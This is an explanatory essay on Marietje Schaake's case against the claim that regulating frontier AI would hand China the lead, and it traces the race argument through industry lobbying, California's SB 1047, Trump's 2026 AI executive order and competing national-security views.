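# Marietje Schaake on the claim that regulating AI would let China win

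## The argument that AI rules would hand the lead to China

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch politician and writer on technology policy. She sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for the liberal party Democrats 66, where she worked on trade, human rights and digital policy and pushed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology. She then joined Stanford University as international policy director of its Cyber Policy Center and a fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to an advisory body on international AI governance. She has written a regular column for the Financial Times. Her best-known book, *The Tech Coup* (2024), is named after her term for a gradual shift of governing power from democratic institutions to technology companies.

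One of the claims Schaake rejects is that the United States must not regulate AI, or only lightly, because rules would let China take the lead. This is the race argument. Technology companies, investors and US officials have all used it, most often about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Schaake holds that it helps companies escape accountability, the duty to explain decisions to a body that can check, punish or reverse them. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but their statements fit together into five steps:

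1. Leadership in frontier AI brings lasting military and economic power.
2. A Chinese lead would spread authoritarian standards around the world.
3. The US lead is narrow, so even a modest delay could lose it.
4. US rules slow US developers and do not bind Chinese ones.
5. The United States should therefore regulate AI little or not at all.

### The reasons its supporters give

Step 1 has two versions. One depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, describes how some officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give permanent dominance to whichever country built it first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass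 us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. The other version does not depend on AGI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards.

The fullest statement of step 2 comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen believes China treats AI as a means of authoritarian population control. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that the Chinese Communist Party intends to spread its AI wherever it powers 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, or supplies consumer apps such as TikTok. On this view, a country that buys Chinese AI also takes on Chinese ideas about surveillance and control. Andreessen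 called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", ahead of the dangers that advocates of regulation had in mind.

For step 3, supporters point to how fast Chinese developers have caught up. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, wrote in January 2025 that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models. Trump, by contrast, has called the American lead "very substantial", but says he worries that rules would put it at risk.

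Arguments against particular bills rely mostly on step 4. In a letter opposing a California safety bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would require developers to hire outside auditors, review their safety protocols every year and certify risks under penalty of perjury. The firm argued that large companies have enough lawyers to comply but startups do not. It also objected that the bill would regulate a model's development, before any customer had used it, whereas American technology law usually applies once a product reaches consumers. The firm said developers might then leave for other states or countries, including China.

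The other half of step 4 is that China will not hold back in return. Sacks said Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". When more than a thousand AI insiders asked Washington in July 2026 for a way to slow development, the economist Christian Catalini asked in reply, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed this first among the objections to their letter.

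Supporters disagree about step 5. Sacks believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Wang wanted frontier models tested and rules written sector by sector. OpenAI has asked for federal rules in place of state ones. Some people accept the first three steps without drawing the fifth. The Biden administration responded mainly with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad. These controls aim to slow China down, and they leave open how far to regulate at home.

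### From antitrust to AI safety, 2017 to 2024

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that one official later judged this a sales pitch. Arguments against regulation that cited China followed within months.

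In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer to calls to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The following year Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same point in public, saying nobody was going to break up China's technology companies.

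*US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces the argument's use in lobbying on specific bills. In 2021, when the House of Representatives was considering several antitrust bills, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the threat it thought they posed to national security. One bill would have made large platforms share data and work with rival services, which the association feared could include foreign ones. Another would have restricted acquisitions by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, which is almost exactly step 4 of the argument applied to mergers.

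Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or had links with. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the argument against a federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, warning that it could make American companies less competitive during a "global race with China to lead the world in AI". Congress passed none of these bills, though they also faced many other objections.

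Andreessen's essay applied the argument to AI safety. It appeared about six months after the release of ChatGPT, when some AI executives were calling for the most powerful models to be licensed. Andreessen dismissed much of the alarm as moral panic. He summarised the contest with China as "We win, they lose" and, as Fortune (2023) reported, urged companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI "to absolute global dominance".

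The first big legislative test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used computing power above a set threshold, along with versions fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. It aimed to prevent mass-casualty events, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers would have had to test their models and guard against misuse.

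Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". An open letter from AI entrepreneurs and researchers made nearly the same claim, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in the Taipei Times. In its own letter to Wiener, dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", and that this was therefore the worst time for new burdens. But the firm wrote little about China in that letter and far more about startups, criminal liability and the constitutional limits on a state's power over interstate commerce.

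OpenAI made a narrower version of the race argument in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It supported some of the bill's aims but argued that the federal government should make rules with national-security implications, and that a clear federal framework would help the country keep its advantage "against countries like China" (OpenAI, 2024). This version used competition with China as a reason to prefer federal regulation to state regulation. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Fortune (2024) described Andreessen Horowitz's part in the defeat as a "winning crusade".

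### The argument in the White House

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). It pointed readers to a letter, which Scale AI published in full. Most of the letter was a request for more government spending on data and computing power, more energy, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Its last point, under the heading of safety without stifling innovation, was a request for standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing AI systems. By April, Wang was also warning Congress against an onerous patchwork of state rules, according to The Japan Times.

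Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that this was the right decision. In March OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. By Transformer's count, the proposals mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright limits on training data. The administration's plan, published that summer, opened by describing a race for global dominance and called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws.

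Vice President JD Vance has made the argument most starkly. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and cautioned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states. Three months later, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Beijing's control. A pause would be a much bigger step than the testing and disclosure rules in most bills.

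In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million. The committee says it opposes policies, including those that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group partly funded by Meta, ran advertisements on the same theme.

### The executive order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump gave this argument as his reason for postponing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that the White House itself had drafted. He was due to sign it that afternoon with technology executives in attendance, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*,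 Associated Press). He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

The order grew out of concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company had limited its release. Under the draft, developers could choose to give government agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that security flaws could be found and fixed first. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, note that the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Most of the rest dealt with the government's own cyber defences.

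Sacks, who had left office by then, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, slow the release of American models and hand China the lead, and that a later administration could make the review compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run companies developing advanced models, also called Trump. The industry was not united behind the argument, since Anthropic and OpenAI had signalled their support for the order. China may not have been the whole explanation either, as one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation".

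Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted the order signed, but they accept part of Sacks's argument. A company that hands over its model for 90 days releases it later than one that does not, and they consider that a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race. The postponement was short, and on 2 June the White House released a version of the order. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that this version asked companies for up to 30 days of access, a third of the earlier period. It is unclear whether the objections about China led to that change.

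By September some of the company leaders had changed sides. Amodei said on 12 September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed, less than four months after Musk had lobbied against a voluntary review. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported Trump's response the next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said some guardrails were possible but named none. House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted the need for some safety measures, and said that losing the country's edge over China would be a national-security threat.

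## Schaake's case against the argument

Schaake seldom addresses the race argument by name. She mostly criticizes the broader claim that regulation stifles innovation, which companies have made about one technology after another, often without mentioning China. The race argument depends on that claim, since American rules can help China only if they slow American developers. Her objections are therefore relevant to both, but the link to China is often an inference from her wider position.

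In the webinar of 19 July 2023 transcribed in Brookings' *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023), several listeners asked whether regulating AI would slow the United States in its competition with China. The moderator gave the question to another panellist, Chris Meserole, who called it a false dichotomy, and Schaake did not add to his answer. She used the same phrase about innovation and regulation at a conference in New Delhi in March 2025, but the remarks quoted in The Tribune's *Need to deregulate and cut red tape* (2025) do not mention China.

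### The tech coup

Schaake bases her case on the idea of a tech coup. In *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), a podcast interview, she describes it as partly a power grab by companies and partly the result of governments outsourcing their work. She told GZERO Media (2024) that companies now make decisions about civil liberties, health care and border controls that public institutions used to make. Companies lack the democratic mandate and independent oversight that those institutions had. Her concern extends to small companies as well as giants such as Google and Meta, because a little-known spyware firm can also do serious harm.

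Dependence on suppliers makes the problem worse over time. In the interview *Resisting the Tech Coup* (Hendrix, 2024), Schaake said that public authorities lose their understanding of vital functions once companies run them. Companies can then tell officials that they are too ignorant to manage the technology and need to buy another product.

Secrecy is another obstacle. The review *Should We Regulate Big Tech?* describes a case from Schaake's book in which Google used a pseudonym while seeking tax cuts for a large data centre in Texas in 2019. Local people did not learn who had benefited until after the law had passed.

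Schaake blames governments heavily for this. The interviewer in Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check* found her less critical of companies "for being predatory than she is of governments for being lame". She says both American parties took a hands-off approach to the industry because they thought it would produce the best results.

Her main complaint is the lack of accountability. In *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023), an interview with the Dutch historian Maarten van Rossem, she discussed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. She said that politicians eventually answer for the damage such systems cause, but companies hardly ever do. She thought the biggest problem with AI was that outsiders cannot check what the most widely used algorithms do, because a few companies hold all the information.

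This also matters for the race argument, although Schaake does not make the connection herself. The companies that would have to run a safety test are usually the ones telling lawmakers that it would make the United States lose its lead. Lawmakers have little independent information to judge whether the delay would be a week or a year.

### How companies frame the debate

Schaake told Hendrix that corporate influence "goes far beyond spending money on lobbying in capitals". Companies also sponsor universities and think tanks, which affects how people think about technology. In Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, an interview from October 2024, she said that lobbyists typically frame the debate, but independent experts should. Her example is spyware, which can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything and then switch on its camera and microphone. A lawmaker who does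 not know this has no reason to make spyware a priority. She wants parliaments to employ their own technology experts, as they already employ lawyers to advise on draft bills.

Schaake thinks the slogan that regulation stifles innovation has been especially useful to lobbyists. In *Big Tech is both for and against regulations*, she wrote that it "effectively paralyzed democratic lawmakers" because they did not want to seem old-fashioned or get in the way of exciting technologies. Princeton University Press describes her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) as an account of companies resisting regulation "under the cover of 'innovation'". Schaake told GZERO Media that the slogan was an "empty but very powerful phrase", since the results of regulation depend on what the rules require. She called it a caricature in a 2026 interview, *From currency to defence, from rights to politics* (Carducci).

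Her best story about the slogan comes from a summit that the British businessman Richard Branson hosted on Necker Island, his private island in the Caribbean. The subject was blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. Investors and entrepreneurs there told her that blockchain would cut out middlemen and give power to people who had none. They also said that it needed no governments or rules, and that places which put up barriers, such as the EU, would fall behind. Schaake says people now either rarely mention blockchain or laugh about what it was supposed to do.

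The people on Necker Island made much the same argument as opponents of AI regulation, saying that Europe would lose out. But AI has proved far more useful than blockchain, so a country that fell behind in AI would have more to lose.

Schaake also points out that companies change their position when the politics change. Some AI executives asked for regulation in 2023. She told Radsch that by October 2025 some of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, welcomed the Trump administration's deregulation. Altman changed his position again in September 2026, when he agreed that the industry should slow down. In her column, Schaake advises readers to pay less attention to whether companies favour "regulation" and more to what they do.

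All this helps explain why lawmakers might accept a weak argument. It does not prove that the argument is weak, because a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true.

### Why China is a powerful argument in Washington

Schaake's most direct comments on the politics of China come from her interview with Hendrix in September 2024. Hendrix suggested that concern for national security dominates American technology policy, encouraging some measures and discouraging others. Schaake replied that the rise of China is one of the few subjects that bring "these very divided Democrats and Republicans" together, and that this creates an opportunity to get things done that data protection and civil liberties do not. She called national security "just a very potent argument in US politics".

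Taken literally, this means that concern about China helps Congress pass laws. Schaake did not say that companies use the same concern to block laws, but this is easy to infer, since an argument that persuades both parties is useful to any lobbyist. The inference fits the industry's appeal to national security against the antitrust bills of 2021.

Other writers explicitly link the case against regulation to rivalry with China. Thibaut (2025), in *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry*, describes technology executives warning that regulation and antitrust measures would stop American AI companies from out-innovating China. Velliet (2026) finds that the Trump administration cites rivalry with China, stifled innovation and "censorship" to justify deregulation.

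Schaake had noticed Washington's preoccupation earlier, saying at the Brookings event that she knew of no other city where concern about China was "such a leading topic". By October 2025 she thought companies had become more open about using patriotism. She told Radsch that they now say explicitly that they exist to strengthen the United States. She gave the example of Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, who preaches Western dominance.

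Schaake does answer the fear that China will set the world's standards. Also at Brookings, she argued that inaction would hurt the United States, because a country with no clear rules of its own finds it harder to negotiate international ones. In early 2025, in *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump* (Rosen), she similarly said that without American leadership on regulation, starting at home, "non-democratic governments" would find it easier to shape global rules on AI. She did not name China there, but it is the obvious example.

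This reverses step 2 of the race argument. Andreessen fears that Chinese values will spread if other countries buy Chinese AI, while Schaake fears that they will spread if democracies offer no rules of their own. Both could be right, since a government might adopt American-style rules and still buy cheaper Chinese models.

### Who decides and who pays

Schaake's objection is partly about fairness. Companies decide when to release a product and collect the profits, but the public pays for much of the damage. She told Hendrix that if AI puts people out of work, AI companies will not be the ones paying for retraining and social benefits. In *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI* (Albergotti, 2024), she described the release of unpredictable AI models as "all one live experiment without many guardrails".

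Schaake uses Clearview AI as an example of how a company can make such a decision for everyone. The company collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet and used them to build a facial recognition product. Facebook and other platforms objected that this broke their rules, but those rules did not have the force of law. Schaake said the database already existed before anyone could debate whether it was acceptable. She told the story in September 2024 on *Capitalisn't*, a podcast hosted by the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean, which Chicago Booth Review transcribed in *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* (2024).

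Facial recognition was also Mark Zuckerberg's example in 2018 when he told the Senate that restrictions would leave America behind China. Schaake does not link the two cases, but together they show that letting companies keep up with China in facial recognition can also mean letting them collect images of Americans' faces.

To prevent such surprises, Schaake draws on the precautionary principle, the rule that a product with serious unknown risks should be studied before release. In McKinsey's *Making tech work for us*, she proposes applying it only in part, by looking more closely at whether enough is known about a technology's risks before it reaches the market. She told GZERO Media that societies should treat technology like medicine, which can be very valuable if people use it deliberately.

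Zingales objected that nobody knows what effects a new vaccine will have in 20 or 30 years, and that waiting to find out would be absurd. He said Europe relies on precaution while the United States lets companies release products and holds them liable for harm, and that Europe has innovated much less as a result. Schaake answered that the important question is who decides when a product is ready, and that the decision should be more public. She did not deny that public decisions take time, which worries supporters of the race argument.

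### Democracy before innovation

Schaake is willing to accept some delay. "If innovation suffers but democracy wins, is that so bad?" she asked on the same podcast. She thinks regulation often encourages innovation, but her case does not depend on this. She told Rosen it was "absurd" that elected lawmakers have to justify regulating at all, and said she would love to hear political leaders admit that rules must sometimes curb innovation to protect civil liberties, national security or the rule of law.

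When an interviewer asked Schaake in FARSIGHT's *The Tech Coup* in early 2025 whether European regulation would come at a major economic price, she said, "It will. We will pay a price." That April, in the essay *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*, she and Max von Thun argued that a competitive economy is worth little if it comes at the expense of security, civil liberties and democratic values, and that Europe could have both the economy and those values.

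Commercial spyware is the clearest example of an innovation Schaake would rather do without. She considers President Biden's executive order on spyware bolder than anything the EU has done, although it came late. She told Project Syndicate that by refusing to use commercial spyware, the American government "drew a moral line" and affected standards across the industry. The government did this even though other suppliers remained. She had earlier told Hendrix that repressive technology is becoming cheaper and more sophisticated, and that some of it comes from China.

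The United States restricted commercial spyware without waiting for its rivals. But this was a relatively easy case, because American intelligence agencies have their own means of surveillance and lost little by giving up the commercial tools. Supporters of the race argument think the country would lose far more by falling behind in frontier AI.

Andreessen and Vance would also object to Schaake's choice between innovation and democracy. They think a Chinese lead in AI would threaten democracy, so a rule that slowed American AI could harm both.

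Schaake's wider position suggests a reply. She told Rosen that AI is "a potent instrument for the abuse of power" and that the line between authoritarian and democratically led states is blurring. If American companies and officials can use powerful AI without checks, an American victory would not guarantee a democratic outcome. This is a serious point, but she does not estimate in any of these interviews how much a particular rule would reduce the American lead, or how large a reduction she would accept.

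### Rules that voters can reverse

Schaake does not assume that governments regulate well. Zingales noted that elected Republican presidents had restricted stem-cell research, in his view without making society better off. He asked her what guarantee there was that democratic intervention would improve matters. She replied, "We never have guarantees that regulation will turn out the right way."

Schaake defends public rules on the grounds that people know how to change them. If Congress or an agency makes a bad rule, voters can elect politicians who will repeal it. Voters have no comparable way to overturn a large company's decision, so she prefers even a flawed public process to leaving the same choices to executives.

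Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, but laws are harder to undo. Schaake describes a Congress too divided to pass technology legislation, and a divided Congress would also struggle to repeal it. And if, as in the race argument, a lead in AI brings lasting power, repealing a bad rule would not necessarily win the lead back. But corporate decisions can be just as hard to undo, as Clearview's database shows.

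The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, shows how hard it is to get the timing right. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, set duties according to what a system did. A tool that helped decide whether someone went to prison or lost their benefits counted as high-risk, while a customer service tool did not. Schaake remembers critics saying that the law was "way too early" and would stop good uses of AI along with bad ones. Then generative AI took off, and the European Parliament added provisions for the general-purpose models behind it. By the time negotiators finished the law, she told Hendrix, people felt that it had come just in time.

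For Schaake, this is a reason to distrust confident claims that a law is premature. But the critics had a point, since the draft needed major changes within two years. She proposes writing laws around lasting principles, such as non-discrimination and transparency, and giving regulators more freedom to apply them to new technologies. That would help laws last, but it could give companies less certainty. She told FARSIGHT that the AI Act provides this certainty by spelling out companies' obligations.

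### China as a model

The argument that democracies should take control of technology raises the question of whether China is the model. Zingales asked this in his introduction to the podcast, observing that China has done more than any other country to regulate the internet, and McLean put the question to Schaake.

Schaake said that the Communist Party's use of technology to control society was "not at all a model". But she said democracies could learn from China that "states remain very powerful if they wish to exert that power". She criticised democratic governments, especially the United States, for choosing not to use that power. The following month she told Project Syndicate that it was "absurd" to think that the state cannot or should not govern the digital world more fully.

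She acknowledges the risks of Chinese technology, and has written that China's intelligence laws give good reason to worry about the data TikTok collects. But when Project Syndicate later asked her about banning Chinese software from internet-connected cars, she wanted assessments that apply the same tests to products from every country. She noted that American companies also collect sensitive data and that the United States has no federal data protection law.

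Zingales was more worried about what governments would do with their new powers. A government that controls technology companies also gains access to their data, he said, and even democratic governments abuse power. He preferred to make companies legally liable for harm, because courts protect minorities better than majorities do. Schaake replied that regulation can restrain governments as well as companies, and that data protection law already restrains both. She was open to liability but pointed out that someone would still have to write the rules on when a company is liable.

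Her answer works for rules that limit what anyone may do with personal data. It is less reassuring about rules that give officials new discretion, for example over which AI models companies may release. Sacks had a similar worry about the voluntary review in Trump's executive order.

After the interview, Zingales, still unconvinced, told McLean that Schaake had asked the right question about who should manage innovation but had not given a compelling answer. He then brought up international competition, saying that ancient China had also managed innovation and had not progressed very fast. During the interview, Schaake had mentioned only in passing people who say that technology "is going to save us" in the competition with China.

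## How her view differs from national-security views of frontier AI

Many people in Washington who have no stake in a technology company worry about China. They see AI mainly as a source of state power and of threats to the state, a view known as the national-security framing. They disagree about regulation. Some want the government to adopt AI as fast as possible and remove whatever slows adoption. Others think frontier AI is dangerous enough to need export controls, government testing and a power to block models. Schaake has more in common with supporters of controls, but she understands security differently.

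### The case for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

Hegseth mainly argues that the advantage will go to the force that puts AI in soldiers' hands, finds out what works and improves it faster than the enemy can adapt. Commercial models improve so quickly that a department that takes a year to approve one will be fighting with outdated software. He therefore wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

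Testing is how an army finds out whether a system works, and a system that fails in battle gives it no advantage. This is a reason to test even though delay can lead to deaths in a war and an army cannot learn everything about a tool in a laboratory.

The strategy covers the armed forces and does not address civilian law. Someone could agree with all of it and still want strict rules on AI in hiring or health care. It therefore supports the race argument less than Vance's warning about a pause does, since that warning concerned AI development as a whole.

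Besides speed, Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to decide for itself how to use AI. He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused similar terms because it wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, and that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. The Pentagon was willing to lose some of the best models available to keep control over their use.

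### The case for controls

Supporters of controls start from what the models can do. A model that is good at breaking into computer systems threatens every country that relies on them, whoever owns the model. If its safeguards are weak, attackers can use it before anyone has fixed the flaws it finds. If it is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run, nobody can recall it. The developer would bear only a small part of the damage, so supporters do not want to let it decide whether to release the model.

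Anthropic's Mythos model made this case more persuasive in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after the company announced the model in April. Until then, the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national-security risks and trying to override state safety laws.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it would require large frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. The bill came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many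 state laws.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. They differ in how far they go:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
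- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

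Supporters deny that such rules mean giving up the American lead. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the Alliance for a Better Future said the FRONTIER Act "protects Americans while preserving America's leadership in AI". Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, hoped that competing independent verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

### From chips to model testing

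Chris Meserole, who then directed the Brookings Institution's work on AI, predicted in 2023 that security policy would lead to this kind of regulation. He was speaking at the same Brookings webinar as Schaake. For decades, he said, American officials had assumed that China would support the international order as it grew richer, and that it would not catch up in advanced technology. Once they stopped believing either, they tried to keep advanced AI out of China's hands. Meserole thought that each measure would make the next one necessary:

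1. The United States stops China from buying the most advanced chips, because developers use them to train powerful models.
2. It makes little sense to withhold chips while Western investors finance Chinese chipmakers and AI startups, so Washington restricts investment.
3. Chinese developers can still rent computing power outside China, so Washington restricts access to cloud services.
4. Chinese users can also obtain finished American models, so Washington restricts the most capable ones, perhaps including open-weight models. Meta had released one, Llama 2, the day before the webinar.
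5. To know which models to restrict, officials must define dangerous capabilities and test for them before release.

By the last step, a policy aimed at China has become one that regulates American developers. Meserole said the United States had always been very reluctant to demand access to companies' models, but he saw no reason why it would stop partway. He was not sure how many steps ahead anyone in Washington had thought.

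Much of this has since happened. Thibaut describes an October 2024 Treasury rule that restricts investment in Chinese AI and chips. The Biden administration also proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers who train large models, and the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote computing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described as the first known use of export-control powers in this way.

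But Washington did not take the steps in Meserole's order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained that the administration was restricting models while favouring the export of advanced chips to China. The administration also acted after one of the models was already on general sale, and without the testing system that Meserole had expected.

Officials would also struggle to decide what to test for. They can define a chip by its technical specifications, but a model's importance depends on what people can do with it. When discussing limits on investment, Meserole gave the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold. Developers could use the same underlying design in military systems, so a rule broad enough to cover those might also cover medical research.

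Even if Meserole is right, his argument supports only one kind of regulation. A test for hacking skills does not show whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Thibaut finds a similar gap in American data policy. A rule from December 2024 stops companies from selling Americans' genomic data to countries such as China, but they can still sell it to buyers in the United States, and Chinese intelligence could then get it through a series of front companies. Thibaut therefore argues for a general privacy law partly on security grounds, which is close to Schaake's reasoning.

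### Alliances and dependence

Schaake is not against export controls, as her work in the European Parliament showed. When the webinar's moderator asked whether Europe would join the planned American limits on investment, Schaake said the EU was "definitely willing to coordinate". She wanted democracies to work together more broadly, through the G7 and with poorer countries that might need help dealing with AI. She thought AI weapons needed global rules. She said governments had never settled how international law applied to cyberattacks, so serious offenders were going unpunished.

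Another panellist, the China scholar Samm Sacks, asked how the United States could coexist with an authoritarian state that uses technology to stay in power. Schaake agreed that the two had to coexist, on clear terms, and warned that a lack of domestic rules would weaken Washington's position in negotiations. In her interview with Rosen, she feared that non-democratic governments would fill the gap, and said that democracies needed to join forces because the largest technology companies were worth more than many countries' GDP.

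Domestic rules would probably make American promises more credible, since the government would have the means to keep them, but they would not give China a reason to make promises of its own. China could refuse limits on military AI no matter how well the United States regulated its own companies.

Schaake's plan also depended on American cooperation. In the October 2025 interview, while discussing the changes under Trump with Radsch, she said that the United States was "no longer participating" in efforts to govern AI. She said that when she was writing *The Tech Coup* she had still hoped for "forces in the US that we could count on", with a shared interest in protecting national security and other public goods from disruption. Together with her remark to Hendrix that national security was a powerful argument in American politics, this suggests that she saw security officials as potential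 allies of regulation. She did not say so outright, and by the time of the interview she had lost that hope. Six months later, the change of mood over Mythos made the hope look more realistic.

Her recent work focuses more on Europe's dependence on the United States. In their April 2025 essay, Schaake and Max von Thun warned that American companies or the US government could restrict Europe's access to advanced chips, or offer cloud computing only in return for lenient regulation. In her Financial Times column of 15 January 2026, *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, Schaake called reliance on American companies for critical infrastructure a "national security vulnerability". Her main example was Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to essential digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

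American technology companies now sell "sovereign" cloud services that keep European customers' data in Europe. Schaake considers this inadequate, because American law can force the companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Buying from a European company may not be enough either. In November 2025 the American firm Kyndryl announced it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that hosts the digital identities people use for taxes and benefits.

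Schaake wants European governments to invest in alternatives and use public contracts to support them. She told Radsch that European taxpayers were "subsidizing the success of Silicon Valley". For her, sovereignty also means enforcing European laws when Washington objects. She pointed to Ukraine, which became a leading drone producer under the pressure of war, as proof that difficult things are possible. However, drones are far cheaper to develop than frontier models, and the EU has moved slowly. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* reports that the EU has scaled down its plans for AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud and AI development.

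### Where the three positions disagree

| | Speed | Controls | Schaake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | American military superiority | The public and the state, along with the American lead | Democracy, civil liberties and the rule of law, including national security |
| From whom? | China and other adversaries | Hostile states and anyone else who could misuse a powerful model | Authoritarian governments, unaccountable companies and, increasingly, the US government |
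| Who decides? | Military leaders, with as few obstacles as possible | Government agencies with the power to test and block | Elected lawmakers, with independent regulators to enforce the rules |
| Where does Europe stand? | It helps the United States achieve its aims | It is an ally in restricting China, but also a foreign user of American AI | It makes its own rules and needs its own technology |

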